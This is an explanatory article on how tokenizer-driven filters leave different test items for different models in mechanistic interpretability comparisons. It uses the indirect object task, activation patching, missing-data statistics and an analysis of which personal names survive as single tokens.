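# How tokenizers remove different test items for different models in interpretability comparisons

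## Why interpretability experiments can use only some test items

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a language model's behavior in terms of its internal parts. In a typical study, researchers pick a narrow task, run a model on many short test examples, called items, and work out which internal components produce the right answers. They then often ask whether another model, such as a larger one or one from another developer, does the task the same way. If it seems to, they make a replication claim, which is a claim that the mechanism they found in the first model is also present in the second.

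Interpretability experiments rarely use every test item that researchers could write, because the usual methods work only when certain words have a particular length in tokens. A token is the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the same length rule can exclude different items for different models. Two averages that look comparable may therefore come from different sets of items.

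### Tokens and tokenizers

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a finite list, the vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding or a close relative. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes a procedure that starts from single characters, joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in the training text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The paper's toy text is "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space. The first merge joins s and h, which occur together three times. The second joins the space to sh, and the third joins e and s. These merges reduce the sixteen characters to nine tokens: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

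A real tokenizer is built from tens of thousands of such merges over far more text. Frequent strings, including most common English words, become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. What counts as rare depends on the training text and the number of merges, both of which vary between developers. Churchill and Skiena compared ten tokenizers released between 2018 and 2024, with vocabularies from about 32,000 tokens (Google's T5) to about 200,000 (OpenAI's GPT-4o). GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has about 50,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 127,000. The vocabularies formed clusters based on how many entries they shared. Llama 3 was in the same cluster as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because Meta built on their vocabulary, while GPT-2 was in another with T5, Mistral and Claude 2.1. A word that is one token for Llama 3 may well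 be two for GPT-2.

A space before a word can also change whether the tokenizer splits it. The toy vocabulary has separate entries for sh at the start of the text and _sh after a space. Similarly, " Mary" and "Mary" are different strings for GPT-2's tokenizer. A tutorial for newcomers, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, gives the example of " ethernet", which splits into " ether" and "net", while the surname " Hart" is a single token. Capital letters can change the split as well. So whether a name is one token depends on the tokenizer, the spelling and the name's place in the sentence.

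### The indirect object task

The running example is a task in which a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest model in its family, performs it. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

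Their explanation is a circuit, a small part of a model's network of linked components that is responsible for a given behaviour. The circuit for this task has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out everything outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's performance on their measure. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, few heads again acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

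*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task again with GPT-2 small, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

### Activation patching

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next. The software library TransformerLens includes a worked example of the task, the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. Its first prompt is a variant in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk, and the text ends just before her name. At that point, GPT-2 small gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 (a probability of 70%) and " John" a logit of 15.35 (4.5%).

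The logit difference is the first of these minus the second:

logit difference = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer)

Here the logit difference is 2.74. This measure suits the task because it cancels out whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's prediction that a person's name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the other common measures. However, they warn that the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

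Activation patching uses this number to find the components that matter. An activation is the set of values that some component produces at some position while the model runs. The method needs two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one, with the corrupted prompt altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. For the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the TransformerLens demo uses the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

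1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards the clean answer, the activation carried information that the task needs. The usual score puts the result on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean run:

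patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. Zero means that the patch did nothing and one means that it restored the clean behaviour completely. In the demo the clean prompts average 3.55 and the corrupted ones −3.55, so a patch that brings the difference up to 0 scores one half.

The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position to map where the information is. In the demo, patching the early layers matters only at the second occurrence of a name, just before "gave". Around layers 7 and 8 of the model's 12, the information moves to the last word of the prompt. The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see what breaks the behaviour, and the prompts must meet the same requirements.

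### Where the three filters come from

The single-token requirement comes from the measure. The model returns one logit for each vocabulary entry, so a one-token answer has one score to look up. If a tokenizer splits "Siobhan" into " Si", "ob" and "han", the whole name has no entry. A researcher could score the pieces in turn, but the score of "ob" depends on " Si" coming before it, and the result combines scores from several positions. Scoring only the first piece is easier but worse, because " Si" might also begin "Simon". If both names in an item start with the same piece, the logit difference is zero regardless of what the model has computed.

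The clean and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens because patching copies activations by position number. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) contains the code for standard patching experiments, which takes the clean activation at a chosen position and writes it to the same position in the corrupted run. This makes sense only if that position is the same place in both sentences. The demo's clean prompt has 15 tokens, including a marker that opens the text. Counting from zero, the second "John" is number 10 and the final "to" is number 14. If a two-token name replaces "Mary" in the corrupted prompt, everything after it moves along by one, so number 10 is the comma and number 14 is "bag". The code would still run, but a patch at position 10 would write the activation for "John" over the one for the comma, and the score would have no clear meaning.

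Averaging activations also requires aligned positions. When Wang and colleagues knocked out a component, they replaced its activation with the mean over many sentences from the same template. A mean at position 10 is meaningful only if position 10 plays the same role in every sentence, and they give this as the reason for choosing only one-token names, places and objects. Their results also suggest that spacing is part of the mechanism itself. Some heads pass on both the name "John" and the position where it first appeared, and the position signal had the larger effect. This signal seems to depend on the distance between the two occurrences of "John". When the researchers patched in signals from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the names, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. An extra token between the two names would change that distance. Researchers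 have ways around the equal-length requirement, but each has drawbacks.

The accuracy filter keeps only the items that the model answers correctly. Patching relies on the clean run giving the right answer and the corrupted run not giving it. If the clean run fails, there is no correct behaviour to restore, and if the model also treats the two prompts alike, the denominator of the fraction above is close to zero and the score can take almost any value. How many items the filter removes depends on the model and on what counts as correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, so the filter would discard about a fifth of the prompts. The original study reported a much higher 99.3%. Apart from the different prompts, a likely reason is that the original figure counts an answer as correct if "Mary" ranks above "John", while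 a stricter count requires "Mary" to rank above every other token. Zhang and Nanda also tested a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on pairs of prompts about facts. It reached 49.0%, so the filter would remove about half of those pairs.

| Filter | What an item must satisfy | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Each answer that enters the logit difference is one token | The tokenizer |
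| Equal-length | The clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens | The tokenizer |
| Accuracy | The model answers the clean prompt correctly | The model's ability |

The first two filters need only the tokenizer and the list of prompts, so anyone can apply them without running the model. They remove the same items for any two models that share a tokenizer, even if the models differ in size. The accuracy filter needs the model's output. It mostly measures whether the model can do the task, but it also depends partly on tokenization, because "correct" usually means that one particular token got the top score.

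### Six prompt pairs and two invented tokenizers

A made-up case with six prompt pairs, modeled on the running example, shows how the filters can leave two different item sets. In the first pair, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt ends with "Tom gave a drink to" instead, so that no name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John is clearly the right answer. The logit difference compares Mary with John, so both must be single tokens. Tom is never an answer, so it only needs to have as many tokens as the "John" it replaces.

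Tokenizers A and B below are made up, as are their splits. A was trained on text with many older English names, and B on more international text.

| Pair | Right answer | Wrong answer | Replacement name | Tokenizer A (invented) | Tokenizer B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | John | Tom | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | Anna | James | Paul | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | Priya | David | Mark | removes: Pri + ya | keeps |
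| 4 | Sarah | Peter | Kwame | removes: Kw + ame | keeps |
| 5 | Gertrude | Frank | Luke | keeps | removes: Ger + trude |
| 6 | Helen | Simon | Clarence | keeps | removes: Clar + ence |

Pairs 3 and 5 fail the single-token requirement, each under one tokenizer. Pairs 4 and 6 fail the equal-length requirement because a two-token name replaces a one-token name. Each experiment keeps four pairs and can be accurately reported as using "four prompt pairs", but the shared item set, the pairs that survive for both models, contains only two. Half of each average therefore comes from items that the other experiment left out.

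Tokenizers remove these pairs regardless of what the models can do. If the model that uses tokenizer A then gets pair 2 wrong, an accuracy filter cuts that model's set to three pairs and the shared set to one.

Missing items matter because results vary from item to item. The eight clean prompts in the TransformerLens demo are all built on nearly the same sentence, yet their logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77. With this much variation, two models' averages can differ simply because the models were tested on different items.

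### Why the loss is easy to miss

The filtering mostly happens before the experiment, in the code that loads or builds the data. In the TransformerLens demo, the loop that writes the prompts also converts every name with a function called to_single_token, and the accompanying text recommends choosing prompts that all have the same number of tokens. This is sensible advice for a demonstration, but names that did not fit were excluded before any prompts were written, and the results contain no record of them. A researcher who adapts such a script to a model with another tokenizer has to find new names or drop some of the old ones, and either change looks like routine preparation.

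Some experiments don't filter out items that they should. The patching code in *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* scores only the first token of each answer. This works for the tutorial's own surnames, " Hart" and " Carroll", because each is a single token. If a name split into several tokens, the same code would score only the first fragment without raising an error, and the item would still be counted with the others.

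Papers tend to describe only the test items left after selection. Wang and colleagues state the one-token rule in an appendix and report final lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, but not how many candidates the rule excluded. Zhang and Nanda's main text describes 145 pairs of prompts about facts, selected from an earlier dataset, with replacement words of equal token length, and leaves the details to an appendix. A final count is often enough for a study of one model, but a reader who wants to compare that study with one on a model from another family needs to know which items were counted.

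## How unequal item sets can create or hide agreement between models

Researchers who claim that a mechanism replicates across two models may mean that the same components implement it in both, that both models follow the same algorithm, or that an intervention such as activation patching has an equally large effect in both. All of these claims usually rest on averages over items, so any of them can be wrong when filtering leaves different items for each model.

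### What has to match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the "same" circuit. Identical labels are too much to expect. The number of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 has no particular reason to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

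- function: the components do the same job, wherever they are
- position: they sit at a similar depth in the network
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relations: they interact with other components in similar ways
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of model weights

Trott treats function as the minimum and the rest as additional evidence. Models can match on some of these criteria and differ on others. For example, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models, using nine training runs at each of four sizes. The heads appeared at about the same time, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training text, but their layers varied considerably.

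Claims that models share components are mostly about position, while claims that they share an algorithm are about function and relations. Effect size is not on Trott's list, but it is common evidence for shared function. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes each model's behaviour in similar ways.

Comparisons between models depend partly on the test items. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and notes that adding the prompts to this definition would make it harder to say which models belong together. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) goes further by defining a component's importance for a task as its average effect over a distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. On this definition, importance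 depends on the prompts as well as the component, so a filter that changes the distribution can change the component's importance.

A model may use different mechanisms for different items of the same task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the indirect object task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. For the indirect object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. The circuit found for a task can therefore depend on which versions of the task are in the dataset. Rai and colleagues did not vary tokenization, so their result does not show that models use different mechanisms for words of different token lengths.

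Disagreement can also come from how a study breaks ties in a ranking, rather than from the items. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in two versions of a model. The overlap (heads in both lists divided by heads in either) was 0.666 when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, and 0.028 when they broke the ties at random.

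### Splitting a measured difference into its parts

For effect sizes, simple arithmetic separates the models' contribution from the items'. Let S_A be the items that survive for model A, S_B those that survive for model B, and C the shared item set. Then:

measured difference = (mean of A on C − mean of B on C) + (mean of A on S_A − mean of A on C) − (mean of B on S_B − mean of B on C)

The means on C cancel, so the equation holds for any data as long as C is not empty. The first bracket compares the models on the same items. The other two measure how far each model's average moves when its own surviving items replace the shared ones. Those two together make up the composition effect, the part of the difference that comes from testing the models on different items.

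Suppose a pool contains 100 items with common words and 100 with rare words. Patching a component has the same effect in models A and B: 0.8 on every common-word item and 0.3 on every rare-word item. A's filters keep 90 common and 10 rare items, so its mean is (90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.75. B's filters keep 60 of each, so its mean is 0.55. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that the component matters about a third more in A.

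The shared set contains 55 common and 5 rare items. Both models average 0.758 on it, so the first bracket is zero. A's own average is 0.008 lower and B's is 0.208 lower, so the whole difference, 0 − 0.008 + 0.208 = 0.20, is a composition effect.

The same arithmetic applies to each component, so unequal item sets can also change which component looks most important. Suppose head X has an effect of 0.6 on common words and 0.1 on rare ones, while head Y has effects of 0.3 and 0.5, again in both models. X then has the larger average effect on A's items (0.55 versus 0.32), while Y has the larger average effect on B's items (0.40 versus 0.35). A researcher would report that the two models rely on different heads.

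An accuracy filter can have the same kind of effect. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads had to be removed from each of three Pythia models before factual recall broke down. From the smallest model to the largest, the count fell from 135 to 4 on the facts each model recalled correctly, but only from 135 to 93 on the facts all three recalled correctly.

### False agreement

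Composition effects can also hide a real difference. If the filters stay the same but A's effect is 0.2 lower on every item, at 0.6 for common words and 0.1 for rare ones, A's mean on its own items is 0.55, the same as B's. This would look like a perfect replication, even though the component matters less in A on every item. In this case, comparing the models on the shared set reveals the difference, which is 0.20.

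The comparison is harder when the models differ only on items that both filters remove. Suppose both models have an effect of 0.8 on common words, but on rare words A has an effect of 0.3 and B has none. If both filters remove every rare-word item, both models average 0.80 on their own items and on the shared set. All three brackets are correct, and the composition effect is zero. But on the whole pool, A's mean would be 0.55 and B's would be 0.40.

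| Case (all invented) | A on its own items | B on its own items | A − B as measured | A − B on shared set | A − B on whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models, unequal filters | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A weaker on every item, unequal filters | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Models differ on rare words, both filters remove them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Researchers cannot detect the false replication in the last row by reanalyzing the surviving items. They have to examine the items the filters removed and consider whether those might behave differently.

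### When removal does no harm

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with missing medical and survey data. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains the standard terms using blood pressure records. If the missing readings are a random subset, they are "missing completely at random", and the recorded ones are representative. In practice, young and healthy people are less likely to have a reading, and their blood pressure tends to be lower. The readings can still be "missing at random", a confusing name which means that missing and recorded readings are alike among people who match on recorded facts such as age and heart disease. If the readings differ even among those people, they are "missing not at random". Body mass index is probably an example, because doctors are more likely to weigh patients who look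 overweight.

A tokenizer filter determines which items' effects are missing from a model's average. If removal is unrelated to the size of the effect, it makes the average less precise but does not bias it. This is true of B's filters in the first example, which remove 40% of both common and rare words, so B's mean of 0.55 is also the mean for the whole pool. A's filters remove 10% of the common words and 90% of the rare ones, so A's mean is 0.20 too high.

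Since word frequency explains all of that bias, one way to correct it is to compare the models separately on common words (0.8 against 0.8) and rare words (0.3 against 0.3). *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other factors. For most regression models, analyzing only the complete cases gives unbiased results if the chance that a case is complete does not depend on the outcome, once the analysis accounts for those factors.

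They also describe weighting each surviving item by the inverse of its chance of survival. A's common-word items had a 90% chance, so each gets a weight of 1.11, while its rare-word items had a 10% chance and each get a weight of 10. The weighted mean is 0.55, as it should be. However, half of the total weight comes from only ten items, and if no rare-word items had survived, there would be none to weight.

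Both corrections assume that the surviving rare words behave like the removed ones, which may be false. For example, a researcher might measure word frequency in books, while the developer built the tokenizer from web text. Names that are rare in books but common online would then be more likely to remain single tokens, and the model might also handle them better. An accuracy filter is even harder to defend as harmless, because it selects items by the model's own success.

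According to Bhaskaran and Smeeth, nobody can test from the data whether values are missing at random, because the test would need the missing values. Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position because they have the text of every removed item, so they can check whether removal is related to frequency, length or language. They can also look at items that model A's filters removed and model B's kept. If B's effect on those items differs from its effect on the shared set, A's probably does too, though this is only weak evidence.

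A value absent from the comparison may be missing, or it may not exist at all. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for clinical trials. If a patient skips a lung test in week 12, the result is missing, but if the patient died in week 6, no week 12 result exists. A name that splits into three tokens is closer to the second case, because there is no single logit for the whole name. Asking what its effect would have been makes sense only with a measure that also works for longer names. When a pair of prompts fails the equal-length requirement, however, the model still produces an ordinary logit difference for each prompt, and only the position-by-position patch is unavailable.

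### How far off the average could be

If a researcher does not want to assume anything about the removed items, the surviving ones still limit the possible answers. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the limits for an outcome that must lie between 0 and 1. If a share p of the pool survives with a mean of m, the removed items could at worst all have been 0 or all have been 1:

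p × m ≤ mean of the whole pool ≤ p × m + (1 − p)

The width of this range is 1 − p, the share the filters removed. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls these limits "worst case bounds" because they give the widest range of values consistent with the data.

In the first example, A keeps half of the pool with a mean of 0.75, so its mean for the whole pool lies between 0.375 and 0.875. B keeps 60% with a mean of 0.55, so its mean for the whole pool lies between 0.33 and 0.73. A's mean minus B's could therefore be anything from −0.355 to 0.545. We can't tell from the surviving items alone which model has the larger effect, or whether they differ at all.

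Such bounds on a treatment effect often include zero and are often uninteresting in practice, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). They also require an outcome with fixed limits. The patching effect can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the bounds are infinitely wide unless the removed items' values are limited. A researcher could instead use the share of items on which the patch changes the model's answer, which always lies between 0 and 1.

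Assumptions narrow the range. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a compromise that limits how far the mean of the removed cases may lie from the mean of the kept ones. With a limit of 0.2 in either direction, A's range shrinks to 0.65–0.85 and B's to 0.47–0.63. These no longer overlap, so the models appear to differ, even though the example assumed they are identical, with a true mean of 0.55. The limit was too small for A, whose removed items average 0.35, or 0.40 below the kept ones. With a limit of 0.4, A's range is 0.55–0.875 and B's is 0.39–0.71, and both contain the true value. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a rule Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

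### Why more items do not help

A larger pool doesn't correct the error because, as Manski points out, when some outcomes are missing, a larger sample brings in more missing outcomes too. If the pool in the example grows from 200 items to 20,000 of the same kinds, A's filters still keep 90% of the common words and 10% of the rare ones, and A's mean is still 0.75. The confidence interval around that mean becomes about ten times narrower, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

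Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an exact formula for the error:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the pool, n is the number of surviving items, σ is the standard deviation of the values in the pool, and ρ is the correlation between an item's value and whether it survives. For A, ρ is 0.8, the square root is 1 and σ is 0.25, which gives the error of 0.20. Multiplying both N and n by 100 would not change this error. For B, the error is zero because ρ is zero.

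One online survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, yet by May 2021 it overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its April estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figures well. For interpretability, this suggests that a few dozen items that represent the task can be more useful than thousands that happen to fit a tokenizer.

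### What the shared set can answer

Comparing models only on the items they share removes the composition effect completely. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) uses only strings that are one token in every tokenizer it covers. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) keeps only test samples that fit every model, so that differences reflect "the model, not the input". The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the remaining inputs.

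In the first example, common words make up half of the pool but 90% of A's items and 92% of the shared set. Both models average 0.758 on the shared set, which is further from the pool's true mean of 0.55 than either model's own average. The comparison between the models is fair, but 0.758 is a poor estimate of how much the component matters for the task. Adding a model to the study can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it, so a third model may change the result for the first two.

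Whether the narrower question is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. Kahan and colleagues discuss a trial of two ways to give fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients' operations were cancelled after they had joined. The investigators chose to study patients who would have surgery under either treatment, because the fluids can't help anyone who has no operation. This group resembles the shared item set, and in this trial the restriction makes the question more relevant.

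Manski is more critical of such restrictions. Economists often can't estimate a policy's effect on the whole population, so they estimate it for a subgroup where the data allow a precise answer, even if no decision depends on that subgroup. Manski describes this as sacrificing relevance for certainty and compares it to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

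Whether the shared item set is enough to test a replication claim depends on how broad the claim is. The shared set is the right population for comparing how two models copy names that are a single token for both. A claim that both models identify indirect objects in the same way also covers names that are split into several tokens, such as Siobhan. Equal effects on the shared set support this broader claim only if there is some reason to think that the models process longer names alike.

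## Personal names that must be one token

In the indirect object task, the prompts can only use people's names that are a single token. When Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, the names had to be single tokens in only one tokenizer. A study of several models needs names that are single tokens in every model's tokenizer. In the United States, such names are more often men's than women's, and more often white people's than Black or Hispanic people's. This imbalance affects a replication claim only if models process some names differently from others, which researchers have not settled.

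### One list of names for four models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for comparing methods of locating mechanisms in language models. Alongside arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, it includes the indirect object task for four models: GPT-2 small, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training. GPT-2 small has 0.117 billion.

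The researchers generated 40,000 prompts from 43 templates, 166 common English first names, 247 places and 319 objects. Some of the names came from Wang and colleagues' lists. ChatGPT suggested others, which the researchers checked by hand. They then put every name into the sentence "I am {name}" and confirmed that all four tokenizers kept it as one token. This sentence puts a space before the name, so the check doesn't cover prompts that begin with the name, where there is no space.

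The check also enforces the equal-length requirement. In one of the benchmark's prompts, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the text ends with "Nick offered a nail to". The corrupted version replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob". Since every name is one token, the two prompts have the same length. The places and objects can be longer. "Car dealership" is at least two tokens, but it appears in both prompts, so their token positions still match. Wang and colleagues had to be stricter because they averaged activations over sentences with different places and objects.

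All four models therefore start with the same items, so differences between them can't come from their tokenizers removing different items. The single-token check also narrows the set of names, which were common English names to begin with. The appendix that describes the list doesn't report how many candidates failed the check.

### When the right name is not the top answer

Filtering by accuracy could still leave the models with different test items. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Greedy scoring, the stricter measure, requires the right name to outrank every other token, while ranked-choice scoring requires it to outrank only the other name. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reported both measures for three other models with about a billion active parameters each, on 500 prompts with 42 names that are single tokens for all three.

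| Model | Study | Right name is the top token | Right name beats the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Mueller and colleagues | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Mueller and colleagues | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mueller and colleagues | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | Mueller and colleagues | 92% | 100% |
| Pythia 1B | Xu | 90.4% | 99.8% |
| OLMo 1B | Xu | 87.8% | 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Xu | 58.6% | 99.6% |
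| GPT-2 small | Xu | 13% | 57% |

Except in the last row, every model almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one. When greedy scoring marks an answer wrong, the top token is nearly always neither name. For OLMoE, Xu found that function words and punctuation outranked both names on about 41% of prompts. A sentence that continues "gave a drink to the" is grammatical, so ranking such a token first is hardly a failure to identify the indirect object.

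A filter that used ranked-choice scoring would remove almost no items. With greedy scoring, it would remove 29% of the items for Llama and 1% for Qwen. Between 45% and 71% of the items would then remain for all four models in the benchmark, with the low end if their failures never overlapped and the high end if they overlapped as much as possible. This matters in practice because one part of the benchmark drops every item that a model gets wrong on the original prompt or on an altered version. Mueller and colleagues describe greedy scoring as the closer match to that rule, and ranked-choice scoring as closer to the logit difference.

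Xu reports that GPT-2 small scores 57%, barely better than guessing between two names, and concludes that the model can't do the task. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% on a very similar kind of sentence, so something in the set-up probably differs. Greedy accuracy for this model ranges from 13% to 92% across studies, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. The phrase "items the model answers correctly" therefore means little without the scoring rule and the prompts.

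Models can give different results even when they are tested on the same names. Xu removed groups of attention heads, chosen by what they attend to, and measured the change in greedy accuracy. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name, which suppress it in GPT-2 small, lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo but left it almost unchanged in OLMoE. All three models were tested on the same prompts, so unequal item sets can't explain these differences. The choice of measure partly explains OLMoE's result for the repeated-name heads, since removing them cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

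### Whose names survive

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and state records of baby names on the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 of the names (4.6%) were a single token for at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) were a single token for all 12. Low percentages are expected because most of the names are very rare, but the tokenizers also differ widely from one another. Aya Expanse, a model from Cohere, has 20,020 whole names in its vocabulary, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has 4,998.

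These counts are generous because a name qualifies if any of eight versions, which vary in capitalization and leading space, is one token. The indirect object task needs the version with a leading space and a capital letter, which leaves 14,528 names for Aya, 10,108 for Gemma 3, and 5,148 for Llama 3.1. The study lists none for DeepSeek, probably because of how the test handled that tokenizer rather than because its vocabulary lacks tokens such as " John".

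Nayeem and Rafiei compared groups of people using 7,469 fairly common names, each strongly linked in the Florida records to one gender and one racial or ethnic group. The table uses the generous definition.

| Names mostly held by | Names in sample | One token for at least one tokenizer | One token for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
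| Asian or Pacific Islander men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The last column shows the makeup of a shared item set, limited to names that are one token in all 12 tokenizers. White men's names make up 19% of the sample but about 47% of the shared set. Black women's names fall from 12% to about 3%, roughly a dozen names.

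Frequency and length account for part of the imbalance between groups. In a regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in a name's frequency multiplied its odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer by 2.94, and the same increase in length multiplied them by 0.51. With both held constant, men's names still had 3.36 times the odds of women's names. Compared with white people's names, the odds were 0.42 times as high for Black people's names, 0.47 times for Hispanic people's and 1.55 times for Asian and Pacific Islander people's. Comparing models separately on common and rare names would therefore not remove all the imbalance. One likely reason for the remaining imbalance is that a name's frequency among Florida voters can differ from its frequency in the text that developers use to build tokenizers.

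### A measured gap between whole and split names

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether models process whole and split names differently, but on a different kind of task. They matched 200 names that are single tokens in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B with 200 names that all three models split into two or three tokens. The names in each pair shared a racial and gender group and were close in frequency and length. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

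Each prompt described a candidate for a fellowship, a job, urgent medical care or a loan, and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". Only the name differed within a pair. The researchers then read the model's predictions at an intermediate layer, before it had finished computing its answer, and calculated a score:

score = sum over adjectives of (probability of the adjective × its weight)

For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For medical care, a higher score means greater concern, so "worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88. The gap is the whole name's score minus the split name's score. They used 100 of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and measured the gap on the other 100.

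Whole names scored higher on all four tasks. The average gap was 0.131 for the fellowship, 0.072 for the job, 0.059 for medical care and 0.051 for the loan, and all four confidence intervals excluded zero. Gaps in the first half of the pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with gaps in the second half across models, tasks and levels of evidence about the candidate, so a few odd names can't explain them.

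However, Qwen alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of each of these averages. Its gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366, Llama's from 0.002 to 0.026, and Ministral's from −0.003 to 0.004. The gaps also changed later in the computation. By the final output, the average gap was close to zero for the fellowship, negative for the job and medical care, and still positive for the loan. Researchers measure the logit difference at the output, so an intermediate gap doesn't translate directly into a bias in that measure.

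The gap also tended to be larger for groups whose names tokenizers split more often. Averaged over the three models, the fellowship gap was 0.188 for women's names and 0.058 for men's, and Black people's names had the largest gap of any racial group on every task. If the same pattern held in a circuit study, the names most likely to be removed would also be those whose removal would affect the results most.

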